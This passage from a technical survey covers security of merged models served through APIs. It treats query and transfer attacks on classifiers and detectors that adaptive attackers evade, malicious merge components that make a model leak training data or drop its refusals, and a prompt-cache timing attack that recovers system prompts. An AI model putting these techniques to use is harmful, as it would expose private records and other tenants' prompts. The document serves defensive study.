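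Rounding scores has little effect on honest customers if they only use broad bands such as "above 0.9". An operator who has to return scores should round them to the coarsest scale that customers need, then run Square Attack against the rounded output to test how much protection the rounding gives.

#### Random noise

Adding fresh random noise to each score makes small improvements hard to see, but the attacker can send the same picture several times and average the answers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the attacker averages $n$ answers for each of two pictures. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

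$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With noise of 0.02 and a real difference of 0.01, the attacker needs 32 answers per picture to bring the error down to half the difference. Each step of the search could therefore take about 32 times as many queries, though a random search can tolerate some wrong steps and might need fewer.

Noise can also change the label when two classes are nearly tied, unless the operator picks the label first.

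Some operators might prefer to give random labels to suspicious queries only. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker could detect this from the pattern of answers. They also point out that someone who sends the same ordinary picture twice could get a wrong label.

#### Scores that mislead on purpose

A more careful defence adjusts the scores to point the attacker in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes one such method and measures a classifier's remaining accuracy after 100 and 2,500 attack queries. The method altered the scores less than random noise or adversarial training did and left accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

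*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that solves a small optimisation problem to choose the model's output probabilities. These probabilities preserve correct predictions and usable scores, but turn the gradient an attacker would infer from them away from the true one. The paper reports substantially lower attack success, and its tests include attackers who adapt to the defence.

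This approach suits a merged model because it doesn't require retraining. But since the labels stay the same, it does nothing about label-only attacks.

### Daily limits

If an account may send $L$ queries a day and the attacker has $a$ accounts, an attack that needs $Q$ queries takes

$$\text{days} = \left\lceil \frac{Q}{aL} \right\rceil$$

The table works this out for a limit of 100 queries a day.

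| Attack on one picture | Queries | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | 1 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Square Attack, average on a ResNet-50 classifier | 73 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Square Attack, full budget used on merged models | 500 | 5 days | 1 day |
| SurFree, adapted to get past a query detector | 1,006 | 11 days | 2 days |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 20,000–24,000 | 200–240 days | 20–24 days |
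| Boundary Attack | 30,000–35,000 | 300–350 days | 30–35 days |

The daily query limit is a real obstacle to the slowest attacks, at least until the attacker opens more accounts. It helps much less against Square Attack, which often finishes within a day's allowance, and it would delay the 160-query test for identifying a base model by only one day.

Price is even less of an obstacle. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that commercial services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. At those prices, 500 queries cost at most 75 cents and 35,000 cost about $35 to $53.

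A limit of 100 would also be too low for a business that checks 5,000 uploads a day. The operator would have to give it a larger allowance, and an attacker could apply for the same kind of account. Starting new accounts on a low limit and raising it as they build a history of normal use would at least make extra accounts less useful to an attacker.

These measures barely affect a transfer attack, because the attacker searches on their own computer. With 100 queries a day, they can submit 100 different altered pictures on the first day. At the success rate measured for a matching component, about 95 of them would get a changed label. Cutting the limit to ten would reduce the number of altered pictures they can submit but not the chance that each one works, and it would restrict honest customers just as much.

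An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using a surrogate to guide the search, which reduces the number of queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that comparisons of such attacks ignore the work of training the surrogate. The objection is fair for most targets, but an attacker who downloads a merged model's base or component can use it as the surrogate without training one.

### Detecting related queries

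An attacker who is refining an attack image has to send many versions of it, and the operator can look for them. A detector reduces each query to a fingerprint and compares it with those of earlier queries. If the match is too close, the service refuses the query or bans the account.

#### Why the history has to cover all accounts

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced stateful detection and measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts the attacker would need. Its detector kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could switch to a new account after a ban. When Feng and colleagues attacked the detector, HopSkipJumpAttack used 21 accounts, but SurFree used only three and Square Attack two.

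Blacklight, a later detector, compares queries from all accounts. In the same study, it stopped every standard attack. Its developers assumed the operator would clear the query history once a day. They estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each reset.

#### How attackers adapt

A refusal helps an attacker because it reveals that the query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues adapted six attacks to learn from refusals how far apart to space their queries. For every combination of detector and dataset they tested, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

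Hiding the scores as well would have made little difference. The best label-only attack for each combination succeeded 93% to 100% of the time and needed an average of 167 to 1,892 queries.

Making the Blacklight detector stricter didn't stop the adapted attacks. Raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of legitimate pictures it flagged from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. For a service that handles a million legitimate pictures a day, that would mean 9,000 false alarms instead of 2,000. Running two detectors together also failed, since the adapted Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

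There is less evidence for text, but it is similar. On a BERT classifier, Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to 0%. A preliminary attack adapted to Blacklight raised the rate to 78%, but it had to change 20% of the words on average, which a human reader might well notice.

#### A newer detector with fewer false alarms

Similar queries can be innocent. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of security-camera stills, and it flagged 96 of them as attacks. Their own detector also checks whether the scores in a group of similar queries change steadily over time, as they tend to in an attack because each query builds on the previous answer. This detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the camera sequences. It needs no graphics processor and used only a few tens of megabytes of memory.

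The paper reports average false-positive rates of 6% for its detector and 42% for Blacklight on photographs in mixed traffic. But it defines this rate both as the share of honest queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are honest. Under the first definition, a service using the paper's detector and receiving a million honest queries a day would wrongly flag 60,000 of them. An operator should measure the false-positive rate on their own traffic before letting the detector block anything. They should also separately test queries from cameras filming a scene that slowly darkens, since the scores might drift in the same way as an attacker's.

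Lee and colleagues also tried two adapted label-only attacks, and neither produced an adversarial example within 50,000 queries. This is encouraging, but they did not try adapted versions of SurFree or Square Attack, which are much faster. Their adapted attacks also never beat Blacklight on small images, where Feng and colleagues reported success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two methods. The models and budgets differed, but the attacks in Lee and colleagues' newer test may simply have been weaker.

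The new detector could also be too slow to catch many attacks before they finish. It took 45 queries on average to identify an attack on photographs, and it runs the second check only after at least 15 similar queries. Square Attack took a median of 11 queries on one standard photograph classifier.

#### What to do with an alarm

Automatic refusals stop careless attackers, but careful ones learn from them how to avoid detection. An operator could instead log the flagged query, keep answering, and have someone review the account. The attacker would get a few more true answers but no immediate sign of where the detection threshold lies. This seems a better use of a detector whose alarms are often wrong.

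Detectors can sometimes catch surrogate training too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that some methods create new training inputs by slightly altering old ones, which produces similar queries. One detector, SEAT, forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. An attacker with a large collection of unrelated photographs could send those instead, giving the detector few similar queries to match.

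*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges that monitoring queries "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", such as transfer attacks that an attacker prepares entirely offline.

### Training a model to resist both kinds of attack

Since controls on the API don't stop transfer attacks, an operator might try to make the model itself more resistant. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) looked for training settings that help against both transfer and query attacks, but found that the two kinds of attack call for opposing settings.

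Their explanation is based on how smoothly the loss changes with the input. In a smooth model, a query attacker has to alter the picture more to change the label. But surrogates also tend to be smooth, and attacks prepared on them transfer better to a smooth target. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, tends to produce a smoother model.

In one small image classifier, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under a transfer attack from 0% to 48%. But accuracy under Square Attack with 500 queries fell from 26% to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95% to 83%.

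Zimmer and Karame then searched 100 combinations of settings for a good compromise. For a single model, the best combination gave 51% accuracy under the transfer attack, 30% under the query-based Square Attack and 87% on ordinary pictures, compared with averages of 8%, 28% and 92% across the settings in their earlier experiments. Tuning therefore greatly improved accuracy under the transfer attack but barely changed it under Square Attack.

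Adversarial training did much better, with accuracy of about 69% and 68% under the two attacks and ordinary accuracy one point below the tuned model's. It can take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model, but that may be worthwhile for a service that expects determined attackers.

An operator who downloads finished components can't choose their learning rates, so these results mainly apply to components trained in-house. Even then, the results may not carry over to merges, because Zimmer and Karame tested only single models and ensembles, and averaging weights could change how smooth the model is. Their transfer attacker used ten separately trained surrogates, whereas someone attacking a merge may have one of its components. Anyone who tunes components this way should run both kinds of attack on the finished merge.

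## Preventing the merged model from leaking private training data

An attacker can also use an API to learn about the people in a model's training data. Parts of the patient records or support tickets used to fine-tune a model can be recoverable from it, and merging that model with others can make this data accessible through a service that strangers can query.

### Extraction and membership inference

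In *data extraction*, an attacker gets a model to produce private text from its training data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on discharge letters, and an attacker obtains one letter with the patient's name blacked out. The attacker sends the model the words just before the gap. The attack succeeds if the model continues with the right name.

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested this attack on datasets including hospital discharge data. If a model was trained only on records of an HIV clinic's patients, confirming that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record.

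Most attacks of both kinds rest on one comparison, according to Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*. They ask whether the model finds a piece of text $x$ more likely than some reference model does:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

A high score suggests that the model learned this particular text, since both models should find ordinary language about equally likely.

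An attack's average success rate is a poor measure of the danger. An attack that correctly identifies 50 of 10,000 patients as members of the training set but can only guess about the rest looks little better than chance on average, yet those 50 people are exposed. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) therefore recommends measuring how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. This measure is also closer to the test in European data protection law of whether someone is reasonably likely to be able to single a person out.

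Merges usually combine fine-tuned models, which are more vulnerable to membership inference than large pretrained models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that membership inference often fails on large pretrained models because they see each text only a few times among a vast number of others. Fine-tuning uses far less data and often goes over it repeatedly.

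### What merging changes by itself

Merging most obviously changes who can query a model. A clinic may keep its model behind a private API for its own staff. If a partner merges that model into a public service, anyone with an account can query weights that the clinic trained. The clinic may have no say over the query limits, whether the API returns probabilities, or what else goes into the merge.

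Merging also dilutes what each component memorised. The clearest direct measurement comes from Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on 3,000 news articles each, including 1,000 that all three shared. Their memorisation score is 1 for the original GPT-2, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each component scored 0.22 on its own articles. The model made by averaging the three scored about 0.66 on articles that only one component had seen, but 0.24 on the shared articles.

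Averaging reduced memorization of unshared text but had little effect on text that all the components shared. A patient who appears in the training data of several merged hospital models therefore gets little protection from merging. The unshared articles also remained detectable. They scored 0.66, while new articles scored roughly 1.3, meaning they were about 30% harder to predict for the averaged model than for GPT-2. The experiment tested only plain averaging of small, heavily overtrained models.

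### A component that phishes for data

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called PhiMM. The attacker publishes a model that is useful for a task such as answering maths questions, but has also learned to follow instructions to reveal training data. The victim merges it with a model fine-tuned on private text and puts the merged model online. To extract the private data, the attacker then needs only the text of the merged model's answers.

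The experiments covered four models with about two to four billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families. The extraction tests used three datasets, including the Enron company emails and European court cases, and the membership inference tests used three others. In the table, extraction is the share of masked personal details the model filled in correctly. Membership is an AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing.

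| Model | Extraction: private model alone | With an ordinary specialist | With the malicious specialist | Membership: private model alone | With an ordinary specialist | With the malicious specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 15.4% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 18.8% | 50.6% | 50.4% | 69.9% |
| Phi 3.5 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 11.9% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 62.7% |
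| Qwen 2.5 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 13.2% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 57.7% |

The ordinary specialist is a useful control. Merging it in left leakage about where it was, so the malicious training caused the rise.

However, better attacks could already extract private data from the models before merging. The best attack on each unmerged model had an average extraction rate of 10.1%, compared with 15.0% for the phishing instructions after merging with the uncloaked version of the malicious model. (The abstract reports an average increase of 3.9%, apparently calculated on a different basis.) Some correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, because the attack did best on details with few possible values, such as gender.

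In membership inference tests, an attacker who could see the model's probabilities scored about 76% both before and after the merge. Withholding probabilities would block that attack, but the malicious component lets the attacker infer membership from the model's text alone.

PhiMM requires the attacker to have a good deal of data. They need some private text of their own to train the component, the surrounding passage to extract a detail, and the whole record to test whether it was in the training data.

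### A component that undoes refusals

Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, consider several organisations that each send a model to a trusted third party, which merges the models and gives everyone access through an API, so no organisation sees another's weights. The attacker is one of these organisations. The third party is honest, despite the paper's title.

The victim's model has memorised personal details but has learned to refuse questions about them. The attacker's component contains none of those details, but it makes the merged model answer such questions using information stored in the victim's own weights. The attacker then asks for a detail such as a named person's email address.

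Lu and colleagues attacked five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, giving the attacker's component a coefficient of only 0.2. Before merging, the models output the exact email address for at most 3.5% of people. After merging, the rate was 41.5% to 76% on the Enron data and 12.5% to 88.5% on invented records. For home addresses, the attack's success rate was 70.5% when the attacker didn't know the victims' names while preparing it, compared with 73.5% when the attacker did.

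These rates don't estimate how much an ordinary fine-tuned model would leak, because Lu and colleagues first trained the victim models to memorise the records. Ten of the Enron tests used the same refusal method, DPO, and all ten ended at 75.5% or 76%. Such uniform results across five models suggest that the data or the scoring set a ceiling. The experiment does show that a refusal can hide memorised data without removing it, and that a fairly small malicious contribution can expose the data again.

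Giving the attacker's model more weight in the merge can make some private data harder to extract. On a Qwen model, raising its merging coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the extraction of Bitcoin addresses from 33.5% to 2%, presumably because it diluted the victim model's memory of long random strings. Home addresses were still recoverable 55% of the time, so an operator can't rely on dilution to protect all private data.

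### Related evidence from multitask learning

An attacker may also want to know whether a whole group of records was used to train a model. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios et al., 2025) studies this for models that learn many tasks at once. A task might be one person's photo collection or one topic on a programming forum. The attacker sends the model samples from a task and examines the representations it returns. Representations of samples from the same task tend to depend on one another, and this dependence can reveal whether the task was used in training.

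The attack worked even with samples the model was not trained on, although it was much stronger with the actual training samples. An attacker could therefore identify a company as a contributor without having any of the records it contributed.

This is only indirect evidence about merging. Multitask training adjusts one shared set of weights on everybody's data together, whereas the components of a merge are trained separately, each on its own data. Averaging might preserve the dependence between representations or weaken it. The attacker also needs access to the merged model's representations, so an operator who sells that access has more reason to worry than one whose API returns only labels or text.

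### Safeguards and what they cost

#### Removing identifiers before fine-tuning

Removing names from a component's fine-tuning data stops it from memorising them, which is worthwhile even if the task has no use for the names. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital documents to write follow-up plans. The names appeared only in the input. Given the text before a name and the name's first letter, one small Llama model correctly completed 25 names before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, though the number of different names stayed at 15.

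The main drawback of removing identifying details from training data is the labour involved. Simple rules can find phone numbers but not names, and annotating 26,306 discharge summaries took a combination of rules, a language model and manual checking. An operator cannot safely save time by removing only the most common names, because frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often a name leaked.

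Removing identifiers does little against membership inference, since an attacker who has the cleaned record can still test whether the model was trained on it. An unusual medical history may also identify someone even after their name is removed.

#### Training that memorises less

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept growing after the model had stopped improving on held-out data, and that it was worse with small datasets and high learning rates. Stopping training early has no drawback and removes much of this memorisation, but it protects rare details least. In one set of 2,000 examples, 20 contained a random number that the model could only memorise. The model memorised these numbers almost perfectly while its overall loss looked good.

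TRAP trains a reference model on half the data and the main model on the other half. It penalises the main model whenever it assigns a token a much higher probability than the reference model does. This brought leakage close to that of an untrained model with little loss of performance. However, TRAP requires a second training run and leaves the main model only half the records to learn from. It also offers no formal guarantee, and the experiments don't include merged models.

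Another option is to train the finished component to withhold personal data. Szep and colleagues found such methods more consistent than differential privacy, but an operator should be wary of relying on them before a merge, because the models attacked in Lu and colleagues' study had also learned to withhold data.

#### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Training caps each example's influence on every update and adds random noise. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure and $S$ is any set of possible models, then

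$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A lower $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Apart from a very small allowance, $\delta$, including a record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 55 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 4$.

A component trained with differential privacy keeps its guarantee through any later step that doesn't use the private data again, including merging. The guarantee therefore holds even if another component is malicious, which is a big advantage over the other safeguards. However, it covers only components trained this way, and it protects single records, so a patient with ten records gets less protection. If the same record is in two components' datasets, the privacy losses add up.

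Merging also can't repair a weak privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (Yin, Zaheer and Li, 2026) considers two models trained on the same data, one more private than the other. It proves that, without details of how each was trained, no merging rule can guarantee a level of privacy between theirs for every such pair unless it makes almost no use of the less private model.

Privacy protection can severely reduce accuracy. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) merged private CLIP classifiers with $\varepsilon = 4$. They don't report merges without privacy, but seven of their eight datasets are the ones Gangwal and Sharma used, so a rough comparison is possible. The table gives average accuracy on those seven.

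| Model | No privacy (Gangwal and Sharma) | Private training | Private training adapted for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 92.7% | 82.6% | – |
| Weight averaging | 66.2% | 46.1% | 49.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 73.1% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| TIES-Merging | 74.3% | 58.6% | 63.4% |

Private training lowered the accuracy of the separate models by about 10 points and that of the merged models by 16 to 20. The studies trained their models differently, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the results support Liu and colleagues' claim that private training makes models harder to merge. Averaging the private models gave the same accuracy as Gangwal and Sharma measured for CLIP without any fine-tuning, so there is no reason to average them. Losses were smaller on language tasks, where private RoBERTa models averaged 80.6 separately and 74.3 after TIES-Merging.

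The adapted training in the last column keeps each model close to the base and looks for solutions where small weight changes do little harm. An operator shouldn't use the second technique without the privacy noise, because *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* reports that this kind of training made models more prone to membership inference than ordinary training did.

#### Contracts on who may merge

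Unlike training methods, a contract can address the change in access. The owner of a private component can require its approval before another component is added, anyone is allowed to query the merged model, or the API returns probabilities. The owner can also reserve the right to test the finished model and to have its component removed. Vetting only the company that performs the merge isn't enough, because that company is honest in Lu and colleagues' scenario.

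The burden of using contracts is mostly legal work and slower releases. Nobody appears to have measured how much leakage contracts prevent, and they can't stop a participant who is willing to lie. They also do little once the weights are public.

#### Extraction tests on the finished model

The final test needs the private records, which the operator of a merged model often doesn't have, so the component's owner should run it, using the same API that customers will use. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recommend testing the sensitive passages themselves, comparing them with similar passages the model never saw, and using more than one score. The owner should also ask the model directly for personal details, since merging may have undone the component's refusals to such requests.

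Testing a merged model for leaks with only one method can lead to the wrong conclusion. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, prompting with the text before a private detail extracted that detail 9.8% of the time before the malicious merge and 5.4% afterwards. A tester who used only that method would have concluded that merging had made the data safer, even though the attacker's own instructions had become more than six times as effective. Testing is a small burden compared with private training and catches leaks that known methods can reach, but the owner can't try an instruction that only the attacker knows.

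## Serving several customers from one system

A platform can give all its tenants one merged model, attach a different adapter to a shared base model for each request, or run a separate model for each tenant. The merged model needs the least memory but separates the tenants least. Adapters need only a little more memory and let the platform control which tenants can use each adapter, so they are the better default when tenants don't trust one another or have different permissions.

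### Three arrangements compared

The table assumes 20 tenants on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 16 gigabytes for a full model and 0.21 for a rank-64 adapter.

| | One merged model | Shared base, one adapter per request | Separate model per tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | All | The base model | None |
| Shared prompt cache | Yes, by default | Normally only between requests that use the same adapter | No |
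| Shared hardware | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Who a backdoored component can affect | Every tenant | Tenants who use that adapter | One tenant |
| GPU memory for weights | 16 GB | 20.2 GB | 320 GB |
| Extra work per token | None | A little | None |

Separate models are expensive partly because most of them sit idle. Kliukovkin cites a production system with more than a thousand adapters in which the top five received over 70% of requests. A platform could unload the idle models, but restarting one takes tens of seconds to minutes, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026).

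Adapters avoid most of that overhead. Kliukovkin reports that one adapter-serving system achieved up to four times the throughput of separately merged copies, which ran out of memory once there were more than a few. He also cites a reported gain of 57.9 times for another system on a 70-billion-parameter model. He warns that these gains can't be ranked, because each evaluation used its own baseline and workload.

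The main slowdown with adapters comes from moving them in and out of GPU memory, where they compete for space with the data of active requests. If tenants request more adapters than fit in memory, the swapping can slow everyone down. One tenant could cause this deliberately by spreading requests over many rarely used adapters. None of the 62 systems Kliukovkin reviewed isolates one tenant's performance from another's, and none deals with admitting untrusted adapters.

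Some methods save memory by compressing many customers' adapters into a shared set of weights, which undoes part of the separation between customers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Pin Once, Swap Light* that the shared weights are derived from private adapters, and that in some versions each new customer's data changes the model's behaviour for existing customers.

One proposal is to train the shared part on public data only and give each tenant a small private adapter. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the private part takes up 0.85 megabytes, while an ordinary rank-16 adapter takes up 13.6. With this design, the model scored 56.9% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 53.9% with the ordinary adapter, though the shared part had also been trained on that set. A platform can merge the shared part into the base model and keep the private parts separate, which is a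 sensible compromise because it merges only what every tenant may use.

### Why merged weights can't check permissions

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes one component on patient records and another on payroll, then merges them. For any request $x$, a layer of the merged model computes

$$h = (W_0 + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2)\,x$$

This formula doesn't include the user's identity, so a finance clerk's question passes through the patient-record weights just as a cardiologist's does. The model can be told to refuse some of the clerk's questions, but a jailbreak or a malicious component may bypass the refusal. To enforce a permission, the system has to choose the weights before it runs the model.

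With ten groups of data, the hospital would find it much simpler to keep ten separate adapters than to build a merge for each combination of permissions. There are up to 1,023 combinations, and each merge would need its own release test.

#### AdapterSwap

The hospital example comes from *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which divides the training data by access group and trains one adapter on each part. A small retrieval model ranks the adapters by how well their subject matches the user's question. The system then removes any adapter the user isn't allowed to use and applies the highest-ranked one left.

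The test used pages from 21 websites and treated each site as a separate access group. The model was given the first half of a page from its training data and had to predict the second half. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was; a perplexity of 4 is like choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

| Base model | User may use the right adapter | User may not |
|---|---|---|
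| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Part of the gap probably comes from applying an unsuitable adapter, which can make a model perform worse than it would with no adapter. The size of the gap doesn't affect the protection, because the restricted adapter's weights are never used in the calculation. However, the data must be divided correctly for the protection to work. If a patient's letter is also in the finance department's files, the finance adapter may learn it.

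Access control by adapter makes the service less accurate for legitimate users. The retrieval model ranked the right adapter first only 69% to 81% of the time. Applying several adapters at once was often worse. Gemma's perplexity rose from 3.1 with one adapter to 588 with two and 1,456 with three. Averaging all the permitted adapters worked so badly that Fleshman and colleagues left out the results. More careful merging methods might do better, but a platform can't assume that merging all of a user's permitted adapters will work. Any combination it allows also needs its own safety test.

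Deleting data is easier too. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital retrains one adapter, which in these experiments had less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model. With a merge, it would have to retrain the component, then rebuild and retest the model that everyone uses.

#### SEQR

AdapterSwap trains its retrieval model on samples from every access group, so someone who studied the model might learn something about data they aren't allowed to see. *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) describes a way to choose among a user's authorised adapters without training anything on data from several groups.

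The method relies on the observation that an adapter tends to respond more strongly to text like its own training data. It measures the size of each adapter's contribution, $\lVert B_iAx\rVert$, and picks the largest. To make this cheap, all the adapters share one random matrix $A$ that never changes during training, and only $B_i$ differs. The platform splits each $B_i$ in advance into $Q_iR_i$, where multiplying by $Q_i$ doesn't change a vector's length. Therefore

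$$\lVert B_iAx\rVert = \lVert R_iAx\rVert$$

and $R_i$ is very small. Choosing among 1,000 rank-8 adapters takes about 64,000 operations, compared with 66 million for the direct calculation and 4 million for the fastest earlier method in the comparison.

Some adapters produce larger scores on all inputs, so the system first adjusts each score using the mean and spread measured on that adapter's own training data. Sharing $A$ reduced accuracy very little on ten language tasks, and the largest drop on any task was about two points.

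An operator can't use SEQR with ordinary public adapters, because each has its own $A$. SEQR also doesn't check permissions, so the platform still has to identify the user correctly and give SEQR only the adapters on that user's list.

### How a shared prompt cache leaks

Sharing a system can also let one customer learn what others are asking. This leak affects any language model, merged or not, that reuses cached prompts between customers.

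Before it answers, a language model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token of the prompt in every layer. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once and reuse them. The stored keys and values are called the *KV cache*, and reusing them for prompts that share a beginning is called *prefix caching*.

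A model returns its first token sooner when the beginning of the prompt is already cached. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured a time to first token of 149.6 milliseconds for a new prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when 2,119 tokens were already in the cache. An attacker can send a guess at somebody else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the same text.

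In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a practical attack, which they reported to developers and providers in September 2024. They guess a prompt one token at a time, keeping each guess that gets a fast reply. Their own guesses also enter the cache, so they send batches of unrelated requests to push those guesses out before trying again. Another group independently found a related attack at about the same time.

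The researchers recovered system prompts with 89.0% accuracy, using about 111 queries per token. A 200-token prompt would take around 22,000 queries, so a daily query limit could slow the attack considerably. They also attacked *semantic caches*, which store finished answers and return them for questions with a similar meaning. They could tell whether a similar question was in the cache 81.4% of the time with one attempt and 95.4% with five.

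Tests of commercial services found shared caches at Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI. The conditions for a prompt leak therefore existed in 2024, but this is weaker evidence than stealing a real customer's prompt would be.

Current software makes the token-by-token attack harder. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, now caches prompts in blocks of 16 tokens by default. An attacker would have to guess all 16 at once, and Addagada estimates that there are about $10^{83}$ possibilities.

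That helps little with prompts built from a form. If an application always asks for the transactions of an account in a given month, the attacker knows everything except the account number and the month. In principle, one request can test whether somebody recently asked about a particular account. Addagada calculated this figure but did not test it, and timing noise may require repeated attempts. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested an attack on form-like medical prompts, choosing from 500 names and 500 conditions. The attack recovered both the name and the condition 59.4% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 34.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and never on a small Qwen model. Larger models generally leak more because a cached prompt saves them more time.

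### Defences against the timing leak

#### Separate cache keys

The most direct defence is to stop tenants from reusing each other's cache entries. The server looks up each block by a hash, which depends on the hash of the block before it. If the server mixes a secret value for the tenant into the first hash, all the later hashes change, and no other tenant's request can match them. According to vLLM's *Prefix caching*, a request can include this value, called a salt. The platform should set the salt itself from the tenant's verified identity, because a tenant who could choose the salt might use another tenant's.

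Addagada measured the extra computation at about 1.3 microseconds per request. His reported fall in attack success from 100% to 0% comes from a simulation that assumes the conclusion, as he acknowledges. Yan and Zhang provide better evidence because they attacked real servers that used salted keys, and all three attacks had a 0% success rate on all three models.

The main drawback of separating users is lost cache reuse, which varies greatly between services. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured reuse in three sets of prompts. In one set of long chats, users reused 31.5% from their own earlier prompts and only 9.5% from other people's. In a set of prompts for standard tasks, all the reuse was between users, at 63.1%. Separating users would therefore lose little reuse in the first kind of service and all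 of it in the second.

A platform can recover some of that loss by applying the salt only where prompts start to differ. Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the benefit for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. However, vLLM's salt applies from the first block. The shared part would still be open to guessing, so it must not contain a tenant's confidential instructions.

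A separate salt for each tenant doesn't protect a tenant's own users from one another. If a clinic's patients all use one chatbot, their requests may reach the platform under the clinic's single account. The clinic would then need a salt for each patient.

#### Selective sharing

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, shares cached text between users only after classifying it as harmless. Every new cache entry starts as private. Simple rules check for things like phone numbers, then a small language model checks the text, and the main model classifies the doubtful cases.

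SafeKV keeps much of the speed of cache sharing. Compared with full isolation, it cut the delay before the first token by up to 40.6% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. In over 94% of test periods, on average, the attacker couldn't tell whether a sensitive prompt was in the cache.

SafeKV's weakness is its privacy classification. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple requests, but only around 50% on longer ones where the privacy of a sentence depended on its context. The strongest main model raised accuracy on these longer requests to more than 90%. SafeKV also monitors shared entries for suspicious reuse, but the paper describes the warning sign as an unusually high share of different users in one passage and an unusually low share in another. An operator would have to resolve this contradiction before relying on the monitoring.

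#### Hiding the time saved

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, published in November 2026, keeps the cache shared and delays replies instead. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive beginning. The first gets a normal reply. If the user quickly tries a second, Mirage holds back replies until they take as long as a slow uncached request. The GPU can work on other requests in the meantime.

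The table gives Yan and Zhang's results for the DeepSeek model, where the leak was generally worst. The attacks guess the next token, recover the name and condition, or use the order in which several replies come back. The last column shows how much the typical delay before the first token increased for ordinary public prompts.

| Defence | Next token | Name and condition | Reply order | Added delay |
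|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% | – |
| Separate cache per tenant | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 44–46% |
| Salted cache keys | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44–46% |
| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | About none |
| Mirage | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% | Under 2% |

For a sensitive prompt on the Llama model, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds with Mirage, and one sent during an attack took 418.

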